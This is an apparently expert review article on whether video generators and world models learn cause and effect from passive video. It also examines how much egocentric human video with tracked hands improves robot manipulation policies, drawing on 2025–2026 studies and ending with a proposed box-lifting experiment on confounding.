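Some of these changes should have no effect on what happens. A ball falls the same way whether it is red or blue, and wherever the camera is. Changing the colour usually affected the quality of the clips least, but changing the viewpoint affected it substantially in every model. The researchers conclude that the models' predictions depend on how a scene looks from a particular angle.

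The best model, MiniMax-H3, produced a successful clip 36% of the time. Cosmos3-Super succeeded 19% of the time when it started from one frame and 30% when it started from five, which show the direction and speed of the movement. Larger models were not necessarily better. In the five-frame test, the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 14% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

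CRONOS's sensitivity score measures whether a model's clips stay equally good when something in the scene changes. It doesn't measure whether the outcome changes in the right way from one clip to the next, so CRONOS doesn't test whether models predict the effects of interventions.

### Time's direction and causes

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what models have learned without having them generate anything. It borrowed a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them, and tested 13 open video generators on 1,232 real videos, each played forwards and backwards.

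These generators learn by removing noise added to clips. They make smaller errors on clips that resemble what they have learned, so the size of the error can measure surprise. The researchers added the same noise to the original and reversed versions of a video and counted how often the reversed one produced the larger error, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

A model could pass this test just by learning which way things usually move. A car driving along a motorway looks odd in reverse, although the clip shows no obvious cause and effect. A reversed clip of a hammer shattering a vase looks odd for an additional reason, because the vase reassembles before the hammer leaves it. The researchers therefore had an AI model sort the videos by whether they showed a visible cause and effect. They subtracted the tested model's score on the videos that didn't from its score on the videos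 that did, and called the difference the *causality cognition index*.

| | Reversed version more surprising | Extra for videos with a visible cause |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video 2B | 58.9% | −0.2 points |
| LTX-Video 13B | 56.5% | −4.3 points |
| Wan2.2 14B | 54.2% | +5.5 points |
| Wan2.1 14B | 53.2% | +5.9 points |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | −0.3 points |
| People | 79.1% | +8.7 points |

The two LTX models were the best at detecting time's direction, but they did no better when the video showed a cause. The larger Wan models were worse at detecting direction overall but improved when a cause was visible. A model that is better at detecting time's direction is therefore not always better at using visible causes. All the models were far worse than people at detecting direction.

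The scores also varied in ways that causal understanding does not easily explain. HunyuanVideo reached 86.5% on videos of human actions, better than people did, but only 25.8% on general scenes. A score so far below 50% means that its prediction errors were consistently lower for reversed clips, so something in the footage other than cause and effect must have influenced them. Earlier research on detecting time's direction found that networks can rely on black borders and camera movements, and either might have affected these scores.

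Reversing a video is not an intervention, and Xie and colleagues state that they are not testing interventions in the formal sense. A model trained on years of video of a level crossing would assign a low probability to the train passing before the barrier came down. It could still predict, wrongly, that lowering the barrier by hand would bring a train.

### What altering a few patches reveals

More favourable evidence comes from changing a model's input directly. In *Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling*, Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues trained a network on pairs of frames from ordinary, unlabelled video. The network received the whole first frame but only 10% of the second, as small, scattered square patches, and had to fill in the rest. To do this well, it had to infer from those few patches how everything in the scene had moved.

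After training, the researchers could give it a movement that had never happened:

1. They took a single picture and used it as the first frame.
2. They copied one patch of an object into an otherwise blank second frame, slightly to one side of its original position.
3. They copied a few other patches into their original positions, to hold those parts of the scene still.
4. The network filled in the rest of the second frame.

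The whole object usually moved with its patch, while the background stayed still. The researchers could therefore find the object's outline by checking which parts of the picture had moved, without teaching the network what an object was. Features and structures extracted this way gave the best results at the time on Physion, a test in which a model judges whether simulated objects will collide.

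The paper calls these altered patches interventions, in Pearl's sense. They do intervene on the network's input, but the network still predicts from association. It estimates what the rest of the frame would look like if the patch appeared in its new position. This is useful because things that move together in video are usually joined, but the method could mislead when they are not. For example, balls and their shadows move together in the training videos. If someone shifts a patch of a ball's shadow, the network might well predict that the ball moves too, although pushing a shadow cannot move a real ball.

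Passive training therefore seems to teach a network a lot about which changes occur together, but not always which one causes the other. A small amount of the right data may supply some of what is missing. *Force Prompting* (2025) reports that video generators learned from limited synthetic training data to respond to a push at a chosen point, or to wind across the whole scene. They applied this to many objects and materials, without a physics simulator to make new clips.

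In synthetic data, a program can set the force independently of everything else in the scene, so the examples can show the effects of interventions. The generator did not need an example of every material under every force. It had presumably learned from ordinary video how cloth and branches move, and the new examples taught it what the force signal meant.

### How many labelled hours does a simulator need?

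A robot needs a model that responds to its own controls, and training one requires action labels. Three projects from 2025 show how much a model can learn from a small labelled collection.

Researchers at Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a video as abstract features instead of pixels. They then kept this network fixed and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering robot arms. The second network predicts how the features would change after a given movement of the arm.

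The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It chose each movement by comparing predicted results with a picture of the goal. When also given pictures of the intermediate stages, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. It was sensitive to the camera's position because it had to infer from the image which way the controls would move the arm.

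Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, provides the most direct evidence on how much video with recorded actions a model needs. Its world model learned from 2,541 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft, and the researchers varied how many of those hours came with a record of the player's mouse and keyboard actions. On two measures of picture quality, a model given these records for 100 hours, about 4% of the total, reached 85% and 100% of the scores of a model given them for every hour. With records for only 10 hours, the figures were 53% and 75%.

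They also tried labelling only the footage from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. Its two other worlds, which have different scenery and materials, appeared only in unlabelled video. The model still achieved 76% and 80% of the fully labelled model's accuracy in those worlds, so it could apply what it had learned about the controls to places where it had no labelled footage.

The same project trained a player entirely inside the world model. The player was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of actions, without practising in the game. It succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts. Its training used all the labelled recordings, so this result does not show that 100 labelled hours would be enough to learn to play.

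Vid2World, from researchers at Tsinghua University, starts with an already trained video generator. Such generators usually produce all the frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. Vid2World changes the generator to predict one frame at a time, using only the past and an action supplied for each frame. During training it sometimes hides the action, so the model learns to predict both with and without it. A user can then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions to strengthen the action's effect. This addresses the tendency, seen in the tests of paired clips, to ignore a changed condition. The researchers adapted the generator to robot arms, a shooting game and outdoor navigation, using labelled recordings from each.

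More recent work supports the same conclusion. Garrido and colleagues trained a latent action model on YouTube videos and needed labelled robot recordings only for its small controller.

### Why a few labels can be enough

Unlabelled video shows the effects of different actions mixed together, in proportion to how often people take them. A video predictor learns this mixture, but simulating an action requires knowing its separate effect. In Minecraft, unlabelled footage is enough to learn that the view may swing left or right, and what the landscape will look like in each case. The footage doesn't show which mouse movement produces which swing, but a few labelled examples can. The number of labels needed therefore depends mostly on how many controls there are and how much their effects vary, and much less on how many different scenes the model must handle.

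On this account, a model learns how scenes change mostly from passive video, and a small amount of labelled data links those changes to actions. The labels came from recordings of people operating robots and playing Minecraft, so both models learned without acting themselves.

Minecraft is a favourable case because the player and the model see almost the same screen. Players also try many actions that people would avoid in a real kitchen, which helps with positivity, the requirement that every action has some chance of being taken in each situation.

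Labels can't substitute for these conditions. Even with a record of the brake pedal, for example, the careful driver's footage would not show what happens when she meets a hazard and doesn't brake.

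## How much does watching people help robots manipulate objects?

Robots usually learn to handle objects from recordings in which a person steers the robot by remote control, and these recordings are slow to collect. In 2025 and 2026, several laboratories measured how much it helps to add videos of people. In some experiments the videos more than tripled a robot's success rate, and in others they made no difference or lowered it. Much depends on whether the videos come with a record of how the person's hands moved.

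### From plain video to tracked hands

The most passive method uses human video only to train the part of a robot's model that processes images. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier systems of this kind learned rich visual features but could not directly improve action prediction. Such systems provide little evidence about whether watching teaches the effects of actions, because a robot may do better just by recognising a mug from more angles.

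Predicting future frames without action labels is a more relevant test, since the model sees hands act and objects respond. *Ego4WAM* (2026) describes a world-action model that trained on human video alone and then, in one version, on video with tracked hands. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compares models that trained on the same 1,000 hours of video, with hand movements for either none or about half of it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, made a similar comparison for a simulated robot with two arms. All the models then trained on robot recordings. The table shows how often the robots succeeded:

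| Study | No human video | Video only | Video and hand movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ego4WAM* | 3.2% | 9.5% | 10.8% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | not given | 70.4% | 75.2% |
| Park and colleagues | 59.6% | 64.6% | 65.4% |

In the first and third rows, video alone accounts for most of the gain. But a 9.5% success rate is still very low. On another set of tasks, Park and colleagues got better results from hand movements alone than from video alone.

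Two other projects found that video alone helped much less. *DreamDojo* (2026) reports that it benefited a robot world model only marginally, but that the benefits were much larger when latent actions stood in for the missing labels. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for robots with humanlike hands. Video alone improved it only slightly, and adding the path of the person's arm helped more. They conclude that predicting how a scene will look is not enough to learn the fine control that such hands need.

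Tracking the hands supplies the missing labels. *EgoDex* (2025) is a collection of videos from headsets that also record the position of every finger joint. Its creators call this approach "passively scalable", because people can record themselves without operating a robot. Turning such a recording into something a robot can copy typically takes three steps:

1. Software locates 21 points on each hand in every frame.
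2. It subtracts the movement of the camera, so that a turn of the head does not look like a movement of the hand.
3. It calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's hand in the same shape, within the limits of its joints.

The result is a kind of action label. It records where the hand went but not how hard it pressed, and it describes a person's movement rather than a robot's.

A robot that learns this way is still a passive learner, but it learns from more than video, so its success doesn't show what a model could learn from ordinary internet footage.

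### A hundred times more human data

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether more human data helps when the robot data stay the same. They trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a model pretrained on images and text, and a world-action model (WAM), which builds on one that predicts video. The human data consisted of about 1,850 hours of egocentric video with hand positions, and they trained versions of each model on 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. Every version also used the same 273 hours of data from a real two-armed robot and 81 hours from simulated kitchens.

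Three quarters of the training examples came from people in every version, so the 1% versions trained repeatedly on the same human examples, about 19 hours' worth. The comparison therefore measures the value of more varied human examples, not of a larger share of them.

The researchers then tested how well the models predicted a robot's movements in recordings they had not seen. They also trained the models further on the simulated robot and ran it on 24 tasks, ten times each. The table shows what changed between 1% and 100% of the human data:

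| | VLA | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Error in wrist translation, real robot | down 20.2% | down 18.8% |
| Error in wrist translation, simulated robot | down 14.6% | down 9.6% |
| Task success, simulated robot | 38.3% to 43.8% | 39.6% to 45.4% |

Wrist translation is how far and in which direction the wrist moves. The gains in task success are 13 or 14 extra successes in 240 attempts. Chance alone could produce a gain of that size in either model, though both gains are consistent with the fall in prediction error.

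A hundredfold increase in human data helped the models predict where a hand should go, but did not consistently improve their predictions of how the wrist turned or where the fingertips went. Yuan and colleagues suggest that errors in hand tracking hide small movements more easily than large ones, and that human and robot hands may need different adjustments to keep hold of the same object.

The variety of the human data seems to matter more than the number of hours. When the human data came only from *EgoDex*, the error in wrist translation was 2.8 to 5.7 times higher than with a similar amount from several sources. Yuan and colleagues caution that the robot data also differed in this comparison, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

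The WAM generally made smaller errors, but the VLA gained more from extra human data. As the data grew, the VLA's internal representations of human and robot footage became more alike. The WAM's did not, possibly because it also has to predict what the next frames look like, so its representations must preserve the difference between skin and metal. A WAM with a smaller video model gained much less from the extra data.

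### Robots that start with more experience

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, varied the robot data instead. They started with π0.5, a VLA pretrained on recordings from many robots, homes and tasks. Then they trained it on a mixture of robot recordings and 14 hours of human video with tracked hands. Each test involved something that appeared only in the human video:

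| Task | What only the human video showed | Without human video | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The apartment | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show how often the robot succeeded, and the others show the share of objects or eggs it put in the right place.

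The researchers repeated the tests with models that had less varied robot pretraining. Human video did not help models with no robot pretraining, or with only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks. On the dresser task, it gave no benefit even at half the usual variety, and may have hurt performance. The gains appeared at 75% and grew again when the pretraining included other kinds of robot. As the pretraining became more varied, the model's representations of people and robots came to overlap. A model with little pretraining seems to treat a human hand and a gripper as unrelated, and so learns nothing about using the gripper from video of the hand.

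The egg task shows how much a robot can gain from human video without learning anything new about cause and effect. Robots in the earlier recordings had already put eggs in cartons. The human video added a rule about which egg goes in which carton, and that rule is a fact about what people want. More robot pretraining alone did not teach the model to sort, because those recordings didn't show that anyone wanted the eggs sorted.

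The model also learned nothing from people about when to close its gripper. Kareer and colleagues found it too hard to judge how far a human hand was open during a task, so they took all gripper commands from robot recordings. The people in the human video repeated each task while wearing cameras and tried to keep their hands in view, so the video was not a sample of everyday life.

### Twenty thousand hours

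The largest of these experiments did find benefits for fingers. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a VLA on 20,854 hours of egocentric video from homes, shops and workshops. They trained versions on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted people's hand movements in new videos. The error followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

where L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. The paper gives D in hours, but at this scale the formula produces positive errors only if D is in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data then lowers the error by about 0.002.

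A robot trained first on 1,000 hours of human video and then on robot demonstrations scored an average of 0.30 on difficult tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or drawing liquid into a syringe. With 20,000 hours of video, the average rose to 0.71, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

*EgoScale* also removed the finger positions from the human data, keeping only the wrists. The robot then did badly on every task, often holding tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. The finger labels therefore carried useful information, which seems to conflict with the lack of consistent improvement in *EgoStudy*. But *EgoStudy* checked finger movements separately on robot recordings, while *EgoScale*'s formula describes predictions of people's wrist and finger movements combined. *EgoScale* also used about eleven times as much human video.

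A small amount of closely matched data had a large effect. People and a robot performed 344 similar tabletop tasks in front of the same arrangement of cameras, producing 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings. The people wore gloves that measured their finger positions. After the large pretraining stage and a second stage on this matched data, the model needed only one robot demonstration of a new task, plus 100 human demonstrations for each object. It scored 0.88 out of 1 for folding a shirt and 0.55 for unscrewing water bottles. Versions that skipped either stage failed.

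### Copying people or predicting what happens

Copying people's movements can make a robot worse at a task. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained robots to place a cup on a saucer, fold a T-shirt and load a grocery bag, and tested them in 1,800 real attempts. Adding human demonstrations to ordinary behavioural cloning made the robot worse at the cup and T-shirt tasks than a robot trained without human data. People tend to hold a cup from the side, but the robot's gripper has to take it from the front, so the robot tried to copy grasps it could not perform.

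The same videos helped when the model also had to predict what would happen in the scene. Predicting pixels helped little. Predicting the output of DINO, a pretrained image network, helped most with unfamiliar objects and rooms, while predicting how points in the scene would move in three dimensions helped most in familiar settings. A cup follows much the same path whether a person's hand or a gripper moves it, even though the two look different.

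For the cup task, the researchers also tested the two kinds of training on human video separately. Training only to predict the scene's motion worked better than training only to copy the person's actions. In unfamiliar rooms, the success rates were 10% for prediction and 0% for copying. Combining the two worked best.

In one failure, which resembles the barometer example, a version that started from a pretrained video generator and was then trained only on robot data predicted that the grocery bag would be open before the gripper had touched it. Bags in pictures are usually open. The robot then skipped opening the bag and reached for the groceries. Training on human videos of the task corrected the prediction.

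None of this taught the robots new movements. Li, Yin and colleagues report that the robots' gains came from handling new objects and settings, and that a model for folding T-shirts could not learn from human video how to fold shorts.

Park and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on the appearance of a particular room. Their model receives one person's video and hand movements, along with a single frame from a second person's video of the same task. It must predict what the second person will do and what the camera will show. Because the two rooms differ, the first person's movements help with this prediction much more than the appearance of their video does.

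In tests on a simulated humanoid that could watch a human demonstration first, training on pairs of videos with matched movements raised one model's success rate from 40.9% to 68.3% and another's from 59.8% to 77.7%. Ordinary training on the same videos raised the first model's rate only to 51.2%. When the researchers instead paired videos of the same task at random, without matching the movements, the success rate was 38.8%, slightly worse than with no human video.

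The method resembles invariant causal prediction, which looks for relationships that hold in every environment, but it doesn't guarantee that what two videos share is a cause. On a real humanoid, the model followed a human video of an unfamiliar toy being picked up in only four of ten attempts, though this was the best result of the three models tested.

### Why some skills fail to transfer

Errors in hand tracking are the best-tested explanation. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used 532 cooking videos filmed with a head camera and several fixed cameras at once, so they could locate the hands accurately. Adding these videos to 150 robot demonstrations per task raised average success across six tasks from 12% to 42%. When software estimated the hands' positions from the head camera alone, average success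 was 25%.

The researchers then added random errors to the accurate hand positions. On two tasks, success fell from 48% to 30% when the errors were half as large as those of the single-camera software, and to 20% when they were equally large. The margins of error were wide, but only the hand-position labels had changed, so this is good evidence that poor tracking causes part of the problem. The software misplaced joints by an average of 16 millimetres, about the width of a fingertip, even after correction for the hand's overall position, angle and size.

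Differences between human and robot bodies also matter. With the accurate labels, a model that processed human and robot actions through the same layers succeeded 17.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for one that had separate layers for each. Li, Yin and colleagues changed how people performed the demonstrations. On the bag task, where natural human movements suit the robot, they asked people to pick things up in an unusual way, and behavioural cloning did worse than with robot data alone. On the cup task, they asked people to imitate the robot's grasp and viewpoint, and behavioural cloning did better than with robot data alone.

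However, robots may learn from human video much as they learn from recordings of other robots. When Kareer and colleagues replaced the human video for the table-clearing task with 7 hours of recordings from a different robot arm, those recordings helped in much the same way. Both sources were less useful than recordings from the robot doing the task.

Force and touch are harder to assess because none of these experiments recorded them in people. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, point out that hands and held objects tend to hide the most informative part of the picture. *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (2026) adds that models that compress video can lose details of fingertip contact and physical effects. The weak grips in *EgoScale* fit this explanation, but finger positions were also missing when they appeared.

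Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that a lack of touch sensing is not the main limit in at least one set of simulated tasks. Adding touch sensors to GR00T N1.7, an existing VLA, raised its success rate from 27.2% to 29.7%, while their own model reached 51.4% without them. This comparison tested the robot's sense of touch, though, so it gives little evidence about what a model misses when it can't tell how hard a person is pressing.

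Confounding could have similar effects. Somebody who feels that a bottle cap is stiff will grip it harder, but the stiffness doesn't show on camera. A model can't predict the grip from the picture, and it may learn that hard grips make caps slow to open. More video of the same kind would not help. Confounding would explain the lack of improvement for fingers in *EgoStudy*, but tracking errors and different hands would explain it equally well.

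Changing one thing at a time could distinguish these explanations. Better cameras would reduce tracking errors, and a more humanlike robot would narrow the gap between bodies. Confounding would shrink only if the recordings included what the person felt, or if people chose their grips without regard to those sensations. None of these experiments included either change.

### An experiment on cause and effect

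Most of these studies compare amounts or kinds of data and count successes. A robot can succeed more often without predicting the effects of its actions any better, because it recognises more objects, copies movements more accurately or has learned what people want. The models from Li, Yin and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues predict the future of a scene only during training. When the robot acts, they produce movements directly, without making that prediction.

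Li, Prakash and colleagues came closest to separating these possibilities. On five of their six tasks, robots trained without human video succeeded 29% of the time, and when they failed, they always missed the object by a few centimetres. Robots trained with it succeeded 83% of the time, which suggests that the video taught them more than what to look for. But the researchers examined only settings where human video had already helped, and a robot can reach a bowl accurately without knowing what would happen if it tipped the bowl.

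A better experiment would keep the people, objects, cameras and hours of video the same and vary how the people choose their actions. Suppose volunteers lift closed boxes, half of which are heavy because they contain sand. A heavy box falls in 90% of one-handed lifts and 30% of two-handed lifts. A light box falls in 10% of one-handed lifts and never in two-handed lifts. In one set of videos, the volunteers know which boxes are heavy and use two hands only for those. In another set, they flip a coin to choose between one hand and two.

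| Videos | Falls after one-handed lifts | Falls after two-handed lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers know the weight | 10% | 30% |
| A coin decides | 50% | 15% |

A third set would contain the coin-toss videos, cut just before each box leaves the table. These show the same hands and movements, but not the results.

Researchers would train one copy of a world-action model on each set. All three copies would also train on the same robot recordings, which show both kinds of lift with boxes too light to fall. Each copy would then predict how often a box falls after each kind of lift. To test the predictions, researchers would have the robot lift new boxes, using a coin flip to choose how many arms it used.

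If the copy trained on the full coin-toss videos predicted no better than the copy that never saw the results, the model would have learned about movements and appearances from human video, but not about effects. If the first copy predicted better, but the copy trained on the knowledgeable volunteers wrongly favoured one-handed lifts, then the model could learn effects by watching, and the other copy's mistake would come from the volunteers' hidden knowledge.
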